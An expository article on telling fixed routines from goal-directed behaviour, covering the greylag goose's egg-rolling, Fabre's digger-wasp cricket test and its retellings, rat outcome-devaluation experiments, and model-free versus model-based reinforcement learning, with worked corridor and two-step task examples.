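# Fixed routines in animals, game-playing agents and language models, and the tests that tell them from goal-directed behaviour

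## What a fixed routine is, and why watching is not enough to detect one

A fixed routine is a sequence of actions that a cue sets off and that continues whether or not it achieves anything. Many animals have such routines, and so do some computer programs that have learned to play games or write text. A fixed routine can look just like goal-directed action, which an agent chooses because of the outcome it expects and how much it values that outcome now. The difference shows when circumstances change, because a goal-directed agent adjusts what it does while a routine continues as before. In the twentieth century, biologists and psychologists devised the basic tests for telling the two apart, and AI researchers now run similar tests on software.

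### The goose and the missing egg

The best-known example is the egg-rolling of the greylag goose, which Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen described in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). When an egg lies outside the nest, the goose stretches her neck over it, hooks the underside of her bill behind it and pulls it back towards her. Lorenz reports in his textbook *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung* (1978) that when experimenters snatched the egg away mid-pull, the goose kept drawing her empty bill all the way back to the nest, then feebly rolled the eggs already there.

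The pull is rigid in other ways too. Its force suits the weight of a goose egg and does not change with the load, so the goose lifts an object that is too light off the ground and cannot move one that is even slightly too heavy. The movement jams if the object is too large, and the goose cannot then solve the problem by walking backwards with it. The goose is strong enough to pull harder. Lorenz noted that the same neck can tear firmly rooted plants from the bed of a lake, or drag a tablecloth off a table with a full teapot on it.

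During a normal retrieval the bill also moves from side to side, which keeps the egg from rolling away. Lorenz and Tinbergen thought this steering was a separate mechanism, a taxis (an orienting movement guided by a stimulus), and they designed the experiment to separate it from the pull. In film of the empty pulls, Lorenz found no sideways movements. They were also missing when the goose retrieved a small cube, which does not slip on the bill. But when the experimenters laid a bundle of reeds at a slant, so that the egg ran off course, the bill followed the egg and the goose tried to get round it and correct its direction. The steering therefore depends from moment to moment on the touch of the egg slipping sideways, while the pull continues even without the egg.

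Popular versions of the story tend to leave out the second half. A teaching page from the publisher Macmillan describes the side-to-side movement as continuing after the egg has gone, the opposite of what Lorenz saw on film. A Macmillan biology textbook states that the response "cannot be broken down into smaller subunits", although the purpose of the experiment was to break it down.

### The ethologists' terms

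Ethologists call a movement like the goose's pull a fixed action pattern. Reznikova (2023), in *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour*, defines it as an unlearned sequence of movements in a specific order. In this definition, an external stimulus triggers the sequence, the animal's motivation influences it, and feedback has relatively little effect on it.

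The triggering stimulus is usually much simpler than the object that carries it. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behaviour responds to only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. His main evidence came from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring and defend a territory. Tinbergen put models into more than 20 occupied territories. Crude models with a red underside provoked much stronger attacks than neutral ones, while a lifelike fish without red had little or no effect. The same model set off fighting when held head down and courtship when held head up. A male raised alone responded in the same way before it had seen another stickleback. Tinbergen concluded that each innate response has its own "innate releasing mechanism" in the nervous system,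 which the right sign stimulus activates.

Ethologists call a sign stimulus supernormal when it is exaggerated and works better than the natural one. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, but Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head. In vacuum activity, an animal performs a fixed action pattern with no sign stimulus present. Lorenz described a hand-reared starling that, with no insect there, moved its eyes as if following one, flew up, snapped, and made the motions of beating its catch against the perch and swallowing it. The goose's empty pull is similar, except that an egg set it off.

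Experiments with dummies show what starts a behaviour, but not whether its effects matter once it is under way. A fish that attacks a red dummy might still give up if the attack achieved nothing. Snatching the egg away provides evidence on this second question.

### How fixed is fixed?

The word "fixed" drew objections early on. In 1968 the ethologist George Barlow proposed the term "modal action pattern" instead, meaning a recognisable movement whose form clusters around a typical value. The term makes no assumption about what controls the movement. Barlow later reviewed measurements of these movements in *How Animals Communicate*. Their variability is usually measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For duration, it ran from roughly 15 to 35 percent and rarely fell below about 1.5 percent. Some of that spread comes from pooling animals.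 In one study of iguanid lizards, 98 percent of the variation was between individuals and 2 percent within them, but male sage grouse hardly differed from one another in the timing of their strutting display.

Some parts of a single performance can also vary more than others. In the push-up display of one *Anolis* lizard species, the opening movements vary, but each animal's closing "signature bob" is so regular that no difference was detectable on film at 24 frames a second. Timing can also vary more than order. *Pupal behavior emerges from unstructured muscle activity in response to neuromodulation* (2021) reports that fruit-fly pupae vary the duration of their movements by more than 50 percent but keep to a fairly constant order.

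Barlow also pointed out that Lorenz's concept combines six claims that researchers can test separately: stereotyped form, a dedicated network in the central nervous system, completion without external feedback, spontaneous occurrence, a steering component separate from the core, and heritability. He thought the evidence was too thin to tell how widely any of them held. Only the claim about completion without feedback bears directly on whether a behaviour is a fixed routine. Measuring a movement's regularity does little to test that claim, because a movement can vary a good deal and still not respond to its effects.

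Goal-directed behaviour can also look fixed. Pellis, Gray and Cade (2009), in *The Judder of the Cricket*, argue that some movements look constant because the animal keeps correcting them. A courting mallard, for example, adjusts its body to the waves to hold its bill at a particular height above the water for each display. Their own experiment used the judder, a rapid back-and-forth jerk of the body that male crickets make when they fight. Six pairs fought on a flat floor and six on a 30-degree slope. On the slope the crickets stood differently but kept their bodies parallel to the floor, and the distance and speed of the jerk stayed much the same. The distance and speed measurements came from six crickets on each surface, so the lack of a clear difference is rather weak evidence that crickets hold these quantities constant. Even so, regular behaviour can come from a preset sequence or from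 continuous correction, and the two can look alike.

Feedback control could also explain why the goose keeps pulling after the egg is removed. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration by Marken (2014), has a person use a mouse to keep a cursor on a target, then cuts the link between mouse and cursor without warning. The person's hand continues for some time with the movements that would have kept the cursor in place, and so does a simulated feedback controller. Perhaps the goose is regulating the pressure of the egg against her bill, and keeps pulling after the pressure vanishes. Lorenz's trials with heavy objects fit this explanation, because he described the goose pulling with the same force whatever the load. They count against the idea that she regulates the egg's speed towards the nest, since she would then pull harder against a heavier load, and she has strength to spare. A preset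 programme remains a natural explanation of the pull, but removing the egg does not prove it.

### Policies, habits and goals

Two terms from machine learning help in comparing geese with rats and software. A policy is the rule, learned or built in, by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes. A reward is what training uses to shape the policy, such as a food pellet for a rat or a number for a program.

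An open-loop policy plays out a preset sequence of actions and ignores observations. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* (2021) gives the example of a cat's final leap at its prey. The cat sets its aim at take-off, so it misses if the prey moves unexpectedly. But the leap saves effort, because one signal starts the whole sequence and the cat has no further decisions to make. Under a closed-loop policy, the next action depends on what the agent now observes, as with the goose's steering.

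A closed-loop policy, which uses feedback to adjust its actions, need not be goal-directed. A habit is a learned response that a cue triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. For example, someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday may absent-mindedly drive to the office. They use feedback throughout the drive to steer, stay in lane and brake at the lights, even though they have no reason to go to the office.

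Several of the programs in later sections are language models. A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text it takes in at each step, including anything it has already written, is its context, which serves the same role as an animal's observations.

### A corridor, a light and two levers

Suppose a corridor has seven squares, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. Squares 1 and 7 each have a lever, and a light shines above square 7. The agent starts on square 4 and can step left, step right, pull or stay put. In training, pulling the right-hand lever delivers a prize, and the left-hand lever does nothing. Three controllers have learned the task.

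The timed script is an open-loop policy that steps right three times and then pulls. The cue-response rule is closed-loop, stepping towards the light and pulling once it is under the light. The planner is also closed-loop, but it keeps a model of the corridor that includes its own position, what each lever does and what the prize is worth. Before every action, it compares the possible sequences of actions and takes the first action of the best one. If the prize is worth 10 and each step or pull subtracts 1, going right yields 10 − 4 = 6, staying put yields 0 and going left yields −4, so the planner goes right.

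In training, all three controllers step right three times, pull a lever and get the prize. An experimenter can then change one thing at a time. "Swapping the levers" means swapping their wiring, so that the left-hand lever delivers the prize while the light stays where it was. The planner's entries apply only if its model is up to date.

| What the experimenter does | Timed script | Cue-response rule | Planner |
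|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training) | Three steps right, pulls, gets the prize | Three steps right, pulls, gets the prize | Three steps right, pulls, gets the prize |
| Moves the start to square 3 | Three steps right, pulls where there is no lever | Four steps right, pulls, gets the prize | Four steps right, pulls, gets the prize |
| Makes the prize worthless | Three steps right, pulls | Three steps right, pulls | Stays put |
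| Swaps the levers | Three steps right, pulls, gets nothing | Three steps right, pulls, gets nothing | Three steps left, pulls, gets the prize |

More watching would not have helped. Each controller makes the training record certain, so

P(record | script) = P(record | rule) = P(record | planner) = 1.

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two explanations. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same however many runs we watch. Watching can tell the controllers apart only if the circumstances happen to vary without an experimenter changing them, for instance because the agent sometimes starts on a different square.

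Moving the start identifies the script but cannot distinguish the rule from the planner. Making the prize worthless distinguishes the planner from the other two, and so does swapping the levers. These last two changes test different things. For example, a cue-response rule with an extra switch that turns it off whenever the prize has no value would stay put when the prize was worthless, just as the planner does. It would still pull the dead lever after the swap, because it has no record of which lever produces the prize. If the experimenter moved the light along with the working lever during the swap, the cue-response rule would get the prize again and the test would fail to detect it.

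The planner's results also depend on whether it knows about the change. If the experimenter rewires the levers in secret, the planner walks right and pulls the dead lever, just as the cue-response rule does, and its mistake shows only that its information was out of date. The same is true if the agent has had no chance to discover that the prize has lost its value, or cannot sense that it is starting from a new square. Letting the agent find out by repeated failure doesn't solve this, because a habit that is still being trained will also fade after enough unrewarded pulls, so a slow change of behaviour proves little. It is better to let the agent learn of the change without performing the action, then score what it does first, before any new practice. Experimenters who devalue a rat's food do much the same.

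The goose experiment is less clear on this point. Once the egg was gone, the touch signals that guide the steering stopped, so the goose had some evidence at its bill that the egg was missing. But a goose that was trying to retrieve the egg would also have kept pulling if it had not yet noticed the loss. Barlow cites an estimate that most movements of this kind last about a second, which leaves the animal little time to notice.

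## The digger wasp that re-inspects her burrow

In a well-known experiment, a digger wasp has much longer than the goose to notice a change. She clearly does notice it, because she fetches her prey back.

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the experiment in 1879, in the first volume of his *Souvenirs entomologiques*. He studied the yellow-winged Sphex, a solitary wasp that stocks an underground burrow with paralysed crickets for her young. She brings a cricket home, leaves it at the entrance, goes down the burrow alone, then comes back up and drags the cricket in. While she was below, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. When the wasp came up, she brought it back to the entrance and went down alone again, so Fabre moved it again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) calls the procedure the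 cricket test and traces its replications and retellings over more than a century.

When the wasp comes up and the cricket has been moved, she looks for it and fetches it. Her next action depends on what she sees, so she is not following an open-loop policy, which would have her grab at the place where the cricket used to be. Setting prey down at the entrance may, however, always trigger a visit to the burrow, even when she has just made one.

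### How the exceptions disappeared

Fabre's results were mixed. Every wasp he tested in the first colony behaved like the one he tested forty times, and so did the next generation a year later. But in a second colony, some distance away, the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in. The first did so after two or three trials. The next day, in another place, he again found wasps that kept re-inspecting the burrow each time he moved the cricket. Fabre decided that the wasps that broke the routine were a minority, though he gave no reason. The conclusion suited his belief that God had created each species with its behaviour fixed.

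Fabre later tried the test on another wasp, Panzer's Tachytes, which kept going down into her burrow alone however often he moved her locust. In *The Tachytes*, he likened her to the yellow-winged Sphex and described her as "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". The comparison leaves out the Sphex colony that had broken out of the routine.

H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells retold the experiment in *The Science of Life* (1931). They too left out Fabre's second colony, and they compared the wasp's actions to cog-wheels, each setting the next one going. But they next reported that the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had repeated the test with a different Sphex, which dragged her prey in after several trials.

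The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the wasp story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). His version closely follows the one in *The Science of Life*, which he listed among his references. He left out the Peckhams' result, so his readers could not tell that anyone had found otherwise. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. He added a comparison with subroutines stored in a computer's memory.

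The philosopher Daniel Dennett began quoting Wooldridge's passage in 1973. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that passes for intelligence. Hofstadter thought people were the opposite of sphexish, because they have a "loop detector" that fires when they get stuck repeating themselves. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the word to express a fear about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Both men cut little from Wooldridge's version, but they accepted it without question.

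Wooldridge wrote only that the forty repeats happened "on one occasion", but in a 2003 book about Dennett, Elton claimed that an experimenter could trick all Sphex wasps this way. Merow retold Wooldridge's version in *Wasps on Autopilot*, an article for a philosophy magazine, in 2013, the same year as Keijzer's history, and knew of no evidence against it. The online Encyclopedia of Life attributes the endless loop to the great golden digger wasp, the species that the Peckhams saw break out of it.

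### What the wasps did

The table lists Fabre's two best-known results alongside the later trials Keijzer collected. The *Ammophila* and *Podalonia* species are also digger wasps, and *Ammophila* hunts mostly caterpillars.

| Experimenter | Wasp | Repeated visits before she dragged the prey straight in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre (1879), first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | None broke out; one wasp made 40 |
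| Fabre (1879), second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | Two or three in the first wasp; others varied |
| The Peckhams (1900) | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, one wasp | About four to seven |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four |
| Teschner (1959) | *Podalonia affinis*, one wasp | 15 |
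| Ribi and Ribi (1979) | *Sphex cognatus* | "Several" |
| Brockmann (1985) | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 wasps made all 15; 10 broke out earlier |

The Peckhams tested their wasp on three days. On the first two days she gave up the visit after about four repeats, and on the last day after seven. The Peckhams credited the change in her behaviour to intelligence, but if she had learned that the visit was unnecessary, she should have needed fewer repeats on later days. Perhaps the response weakened with repetition and recovered overnight, which would not require her to understand what the visit was for.

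Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen, attributed the long runs of repeated inspections he observed to an internal state that governs the wasp while she draws in a caterpillar. During this state she can choose among only a few movements, so her behaviour changes slowly.

Jane Brockmann's test was by far the most systematic. She used 16 positions around the entrance, at distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres in four directions, including the place where the wasp herself had left the prey. Brockmann moved the prey to the other 15 in random order and put it back in the normal place last. Twelve of the 31 wasps re-inspected the burrow all 15 times. Ten dragged the prey in from one of the other positions, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four repeated the routine to the end and five broke out of it. Keijzer does not say what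 the remaining five did.

The last position is a useful control, because the wasps always drew the prey in from there. Even a wasp that had just made 15 extra visits could still draw it in, so neither exhaustion nor general disturbance can explain why she had kept repeating them. Her response depended on where the prey lay, which resembles the cue-response rule in the corridor. If the prey is in place, she pulls it in, and if it is not, she fetches it and goes down again.

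None of these experiments shows that a wasp would repeat forever. Fabre stopped when his patience ran out, and Brockmann stopped when she ran out of positions. Suppose that every wasp has the same small chance *p* of breaking out on each trial, so that her chance of lasting *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Leaving aside the nine wasps that gave up or did not finish, 12 of Brockmann's remaining 22 lasted 15 trials. Then

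(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 12/22, so *p* ≈ 0.04, and (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.2.

On this assumption, about one wasp in five would go forty trials without breaking out of the routine, and each of those would still have a 4 percent chance of breaking out on the next trial. Fabre tested a different species, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows that a single long run proves little.

The assumption that all wasps are alike is probably wrong too. If every wasp had a 4 percent chance of breaking the routine on each trial, fewer than 1 percent would break it as early as the Peckhams' wasp did on all three days. Either individual wasps differ or the result depends on the procedure, since the Peckhams moved the prey five or six inches (13 to 15 centimetres) and Brockmann moved it at most 8 centimetres. Separating these explanations requires testing many wasps, many times each, in the same way. Results from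 a single group can mislead. Someone who had visited only the second of Fabre's colonies, for example, would have concluded that the yellow-winged Sphex learns quickly.

### What the visit might be for

Walter Teschner noticed that the second visit may have a purpose for some wasps, although the test treats it as pointless because the wasp has just been down the burrow. One group of *Ammophila sabulosa* goes in head first, turns round inside and comes out head first, ready to grip the caterpillar and back in with it. These wasps use the visit to turn round, and they have to do so again each time the experimenter moves the prey and they bring it back. A fully goal-directed wasp with no other way of turning would also repeat the visit forty times.

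Fabre's account leaves it unclear whether his wasps turned round inside the burrow, but the Peckhams' wasp did. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on sand wasps, presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour, although it describes the wasp running down the shaft and turning round there.

However, turning cannot explain everything. *Ammophila adriaansei* backs out of her burrow and turns round above ground, yet she repeated the visit up to twenty times. In *Ammophila sabulosa*, wasps that turned inside and wasps that turned outside both broke out of the routine after three or four repeats. To do so, those that usually turned inside had to adopt a new movement by turning at the entrance. The Peckhams' wasp also had alternatives, since when she finally skipped the visit, she went in backwards on two of the days and head first on the other.

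Brockmann instead thought that the repeated repositioning and re-entry was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily lodges in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes up, so the experimenter's trick resembles a problem wasps already face. Teschner found that caterpillars often slide away on their own on sandy slopes.

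The visit could also be a check for intruders, since parasites are common around the nests. Females of the great golden digger wasp may share a nest and will fight if they meet inside it, according to the Encyclopedia of Life, so a wasp that carries prey in without looking first risks a fight. Each trip to fetch the prey leaves the burrow unguarded again, which might make another look worthwhile. Fabre considered parasites as an explanation but was unsure. The parasitic flies he watched waited at the entrances and never went in, and they could lay their eggs on a cricket left outside. Some related wasps skip the visit. Fabre saw a mantis-hunting Tachytes land at her burrow and go straight in with her prey trailing behind her.

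Repeating the visit is no evidence of rigidity if it achieves something on every trial, as it does for a wasp that can turn around only inside the burrow, because a flexible wasp would repeat it too. But the visit may only have been useful on average over many generations. That would explain why natural selection favoured the rule, but the wasp may still follow it blindly. Egg-rolling is useful to geese too, and ethologists still class it as a fixed action pattern. Brockmann's argument about lodged prey explains why the rule evolved. To show that the individual wasp is flexible, someone would have to find that she skips the visit when the prey is in no danger of lodging.

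An experimenter therefore needs to know what a repeated step does before counting the repeats. This also applies to software. One program that plays the puzzle game Sokoban gains time to plan by walking in circles.

Fabre did run one test in which the step had no obvious use. A Languedocian Sphex had laid her egg on her prey and was sealing the burrow for good when he pushed her aside, opened the burrow, and took out the prey with the egg on it. The wasp went in, stayed for a few moments, came out and sealed the empty burrow as carefully as before. Nearly a week later it was still sealed and she had not used it again. Unlike the goose, this wasp had time to discover the loss before she carried on, and sealing an empty burrow does nothing for her young. If she did detect in the dark that the cell was empty, this is better evidence of a fixed routine than the forty visits. But Fabre describes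 only one such wasp in detail, along with a similar case in another species, and these are too few animals to generalise from, as in the cricket test.

### Keijzer's objection and Dennett's reply

Keijzer argues that the anecdote misleads people about insects, partly because the results were mixed from the start and partly because the test covers only a small part of what the wasps do. A female *Ammophila adriaansei*, the species that repeated the routine up to twenty times, looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. Before provisioning a nest again, she visits it without prey. Baerends and his future wife replaced the burrows with plaster nests and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how many they brought, and a single inspection could affect their behaviour into the next day. So at least some inspections gather information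 that the wasp uses.

Teschner also watched one wasp, number 91 in his records, face what was in effect a natural version of the cricket test. Six times, her caterpillar slid down a steep slope when she let go of it to turn round. On the seventh attempt she succeeded with a new method, gripping it by the middle instead of the front, dragging it to a point above the hole, and holding it back with her legs while she turned.

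Keijzer suggests two reasons why the simpler story lasted. One is that people with opposing views could use it, Fabre to separate instinct from the human mind and Wooldridge to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too. The other draws on a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson, in which moving shapes stopped seeming alive to people who controlled the display themselves. A wasp may likewise stop seeming like an agent when an experimenter can apparently restart it at will. Both suggestions are plausible, but Keijzer does not test them.

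Keijzer is right that the cricket test cannot support a general claim about insect minds. But his closing remark that wasps do not stay stuck in an endless loop goes too far the other way. In Brockmann's experiment, 12 of 31 wasps repeated the visit to the end, which was the most common outcome, although 15 repeats are far from endless.

Dennett accepted the correction in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), acknowledging that the standard account was oversimplified and the wasp less stupid than the legend. He kept the concept of sphexishness, which is reasonable because the word describes a kind of behaviour, and experiments can test whether a given wasp shows it. The correction does remove the impression that the answer must be yes or no. Some wasps break out of the routine after three trials and others are still repeating it after fifteen, so reporting how many repeats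 each animal makes, and under what conditions, is more informative than calling the species sphexish.

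## Rats that keep pressing a lever for worthless food

A digger wasp inspects her burrow without having learned to, but a rat has to learn to press a lever for food. Psychologists long disagreed about what the rat learns. Drummond and Niv describe the two main positions in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Edward Thorndike thought that food strengthens a link between a situation and a response but is not itself part of what the animal learns, which would make the press a habit. Edward Tolman thought that the animal learns that pressing makes food appear, so the press could be a goal-directed action.

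A hungry rat presses the lever whether it is following a fixed routine or pursuing the food as a goal. If the food loses its value, only a rat that connects pressing with that food has a reason to stop. Adams and Dickinson (1981) used this prediction to build a test now known as outcome devaluation.

### Train, devalue, test

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat the same food, and injects it with lithium chloride. The injection makes the rat ill, so it comes to dislike the food. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, which now delivers nothing, and counts the presses. A comparison group goes through the same steps with harmless injections of salt water. Some experimenters devalue the food more gently, by letting the rat eat its fill just before the test.

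The devaluation has to happen away from the lever. If the rat fell ill after pressing, the illness would punish pressing directly, and even a rat acting only from habit would press less. Because the rat neither sees nor presses the lever in the second phase, any link between the lever and pressing should stay intact.

The test has to be unrewarded for a similar reason. If presses delivered the spoiled food, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. Withholding all food avoids this, but it also makes rats press less over time, even when they still like the food, so experimenters need the comparison group. They usually also offer the rat the food afterwards, because a rat that still eats it has a good reason to press.

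### How training changes the result

Adams (1982) found that the result depends on how much training the rat has had. According to *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014), rats that had made about 250 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had made them ill, but devaluing the food this way made no difference after about 500. Tolman was therefore right about rats early in training, and Thorndike about rats trained for longer.

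Brain damage can reverse either result. After long training, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, became sensitive to devaluation again. After moderate training, rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, lost this sensitivity. Drummond and Niv take this as evidence of two separate systems, each able to control the lever press when the other isn't working.

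The reward schedule also affects how easily habits form. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, food arrives for the first press after a certain time has passed, so extra presses earn very little. Habits take over more easily on interval schedules because the link between pressing and food is weaker, according to *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015). Rats that can choose between two levers that earn different foods stay sensitive to devaluation for longer.

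Devaluation changes the food's value without changing its link to the lever. Contingency degradation leaves the food's value alone but removes the link, because the experimenter starts delivering the food whether or not the rat presses. Rats normally respond by pressing less, but they are slower to do so after long training, according to the review of this work in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023). Damage to the dorsolateral striatum partly prevents this effect of training.

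Contingency degradation is usually the harder test to interpret. The rat learns about the change while it can still press, so the experimenter measures only a difference in speed.

### Cached values and computed values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explained these results with two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. Under model-free control, the agent stores a number, called a cached value, for each action in each situation. This number estimates the reward that will follow, and the agent corrects it after each attempt. Under model-based control, the agent calculates an action's value when needed, using a stored model like that of the planner in the corridor.

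Suppose that food is worth 1 and that the cached value of pressing, *Q*, starts at 0. After each press, the model-free agent moves *Q* a tenth of the way towards the reward *r* that it received:

*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1 × (*r* − *Q*).

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. After *n* rewarded presses, *Q* = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50. The model-based agent instead stores the probability that pressing gives food, which is 1, and the value of the food, which is also 1. It multiplies them to get the value of pressing, which is 1.

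Now both agents eat the food away from the lever and fall ill. The model-based agent sets the worth of food to 0, so the value of pressing becomes 1 × 0 = 0. The model-free agent did not press the lever during this step, so it has no prediction error for pressing and *Q* stays at 0.995. It cannot subtract the part of *Q* that came from food, because *Q* doesn't record which rewards contributed to it. If grooming is worth 0.2 to both agents, the model-based agent starts the test by grooming and the model-free agent starts by pressing.

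The model-free agent eventually stops pressing too, because each unrewarded press in the test multiplies *Q* by 0.9. After 16 presses, *Q* is below 0.2 and the agent starts grooming. A model-free agent whose food was still good would stop at the same point. Insensitivity to devaluation therefore means that the group whose food was devalued presses as much as the group whose food was not.

Daw and colleagues also proposed a reason training length matters. In their theory, each system estimates how reliable its own value is, and the more reliable system controls the action. Cached values become more reliable with practice, while computed values become less reliable the further ahead the agent has to look. This fits an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. The rats trained while hungry and were tested when full. They kept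 pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less, so the lever press seemed to be habitual and the chain pull goal-directed.

An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the successor representation, in which an agent caches how often it expects to reach each later state and stores the reward in each state separately. The value of being in state *s* is then

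*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) × *R*(*s′*),

where *M* is the expected number of visits to state *s′*, with later visits counting for less, and *R* is the reward there. If the agent learns that food is worth 0, the value of everything that leads to food changes at once.

But *M* merges all the intermediate steps into one total. Suppose pressing the lever opens a door to a room with food, and someone puts the agent in the room, where it sees that the food is gone. A planner would know that pressing the lever was now pointless. The agent with the successor representation would still press, because its cached prediction would still be that pressing leads to food. Like swapping the levers in the corridor, this change reveals a difference between the two agents that devaluation does not.

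### The two-step task

Researchers can also estimate how model-based someone's choices are without devaluing anything. In Gillan and colleagues' version of the two-step task, a participant chooses between two patterns on a screen. Pattern A leads to state 1 on 70 percent of trials and to state 2 on the other 30 percent, and these percentages are reversed for pattern B. Each state then pays out a coin with a probability that drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent.

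Suppose an agent chooses A, lands in state 2 by a rare transition and wins a coin. A model-free agent raises its cached value for A and tends to choose A again. A model-based agent raises its value for state 2 and switches to B, which leads there more often. The two agents' tendencies differ only after rare transitions.

| Last trial | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Repeats its choice | Repeats its choice |
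| Rare transition, coin | Repeats its choice | Switches |
| Common transition, no coin | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no coin | Switches | Repeats its choice |

Gillan and colleagues tested 90 people online and found a mixture of the two patterns. The participants played for gold and silver coins in two separate games. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so any more of those coins would be worthless. Each choice cost one cent, so continuing to play for those coins lost money. In the unrewarded test that followed, many participants either completely stopped playing for the worthless coin or played for both coins equally.

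The people whose earlier choices had been more model-based were also more sensitive to devaluation, and a second experiment with 95 new participants gave the same result. This supports the theory's link between model-based control and goal-directed action. The theory also links habits to model-free learning, so strong model-free learners should have shown more habits, but the strength of model-free learning did not predict habits in either experiment.

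### What a habit consists of

One explanation is that habits do not depend on value at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, propose that an action becomes habitual simply because the agent has repeated it. A simple version of the idea replaces the reward in the earlier formula with a number *a*, which is 1 if the agent performed the action and 0 if it did not:

*H* ← *H* + 0.1 × (*a* − *H*).

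After 50 presses in a row, the habit strength *H* is 0.995 whatever the presses earned. Devaluation changes neither *H* nor *Q*, so the standard test cannot separate the two theories. They differ when presses go unrewarded, because each unrewarded press lowers *Q* but raises *H*. If habit strength works like *H*, something other than the habit has to stop the rat from pressing. Miller and colleagues show that their model also reproduces the effects of contingency degradation and reward schedules, as well as people's tendency to repeat earlier choices.

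*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by varying how often people made a response independently of its value. More repetition produced stronger habits. The strength of these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit, so researchers who define habit by repetition may be measuring something different from those who define it by value.

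*Hierarchical Action Control* reports an experiment that poses a difficulty for the value-free theory. Rats learned two sequences of actions, each with its own outcome. Their individual responses were insensitive to devaluation and contingency degradation, as habits should be. But the rats performed a whole sequence less often when its outcome lost its value or its link with the sequence. This should not have happened if the sequences were habits without value.

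Dezfouli and colleagues offer a theory that fits this result. They think that with practice a rat joins several actions into one unit, which it chooses as a whole and carries out without reconsidering. A rat in a standard experiment presses the lever, goes to the food tray, eats, and returns to the lever. After long training, "go to the tray, then press" may become a single unit. The food arrives partway through this unit, and the rat does not reconsider what the food is worth when it chooses the unit. The rat's choice of unit is goal-directed, but within the unit it follows something close to an open-loop policy.

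This would also explain why rats with two levers stay flexible. What they do after visiting the tray varies, so no fixed unit can form. The model-free theory offers a different explanation, that the rat keeps planning because it needs to track which of two similar options is better.

Dezfouli and colleagues found signs of such units in people. Fifteen volunteers did a two-step task, making a choice at each step. When a pair of choices had just been rewarded and a volunteer repeated the first, they tended to repeat the second too, even in a different state where they had no particular reason to make that choice. They seemed to have settled on both choices before making the first. Model-free control does not predict this pattern, because a model-free agent chooses afresh in each state.

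Dezfouli and colleagues then gave 20 rats about 450 rewards each, made the food aversive for half of them, and tested all of them for ten minutes without rewards. In the first five minutes the two groups pressed about equally, as overtrained rats should. In the last five, the rats whose food had been made aversive pressed significantly less, so a five-minute test would have shown only a habit. A fading cached value cannot explain this later difference, because it would fade equally in both groups. The researchers had predicted the result, reasoning that fast, automatic sequences become less useful once rewards stop. They accept that the rats may instead have reacted to a change in their surroundings, since the absence of food was new.

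The result of a devaluation test also depends on how strongly the reward is devalued. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts the action that earns it. Partial devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill, left the cue's effect intact, but complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. So an action that continues after a weak devaluation may still be sensitive to a larger loss of value.

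### Five failures to overtrain people

Overtraining produces habits fairly reliably in rats, but the evidence from people is much weaker. Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect in 2009 with 31 participants who pressed keys for snacks. Participants were less sensitive to devaluation after three days of training than after one. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues described five attempts to find the effect, including two to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of them.

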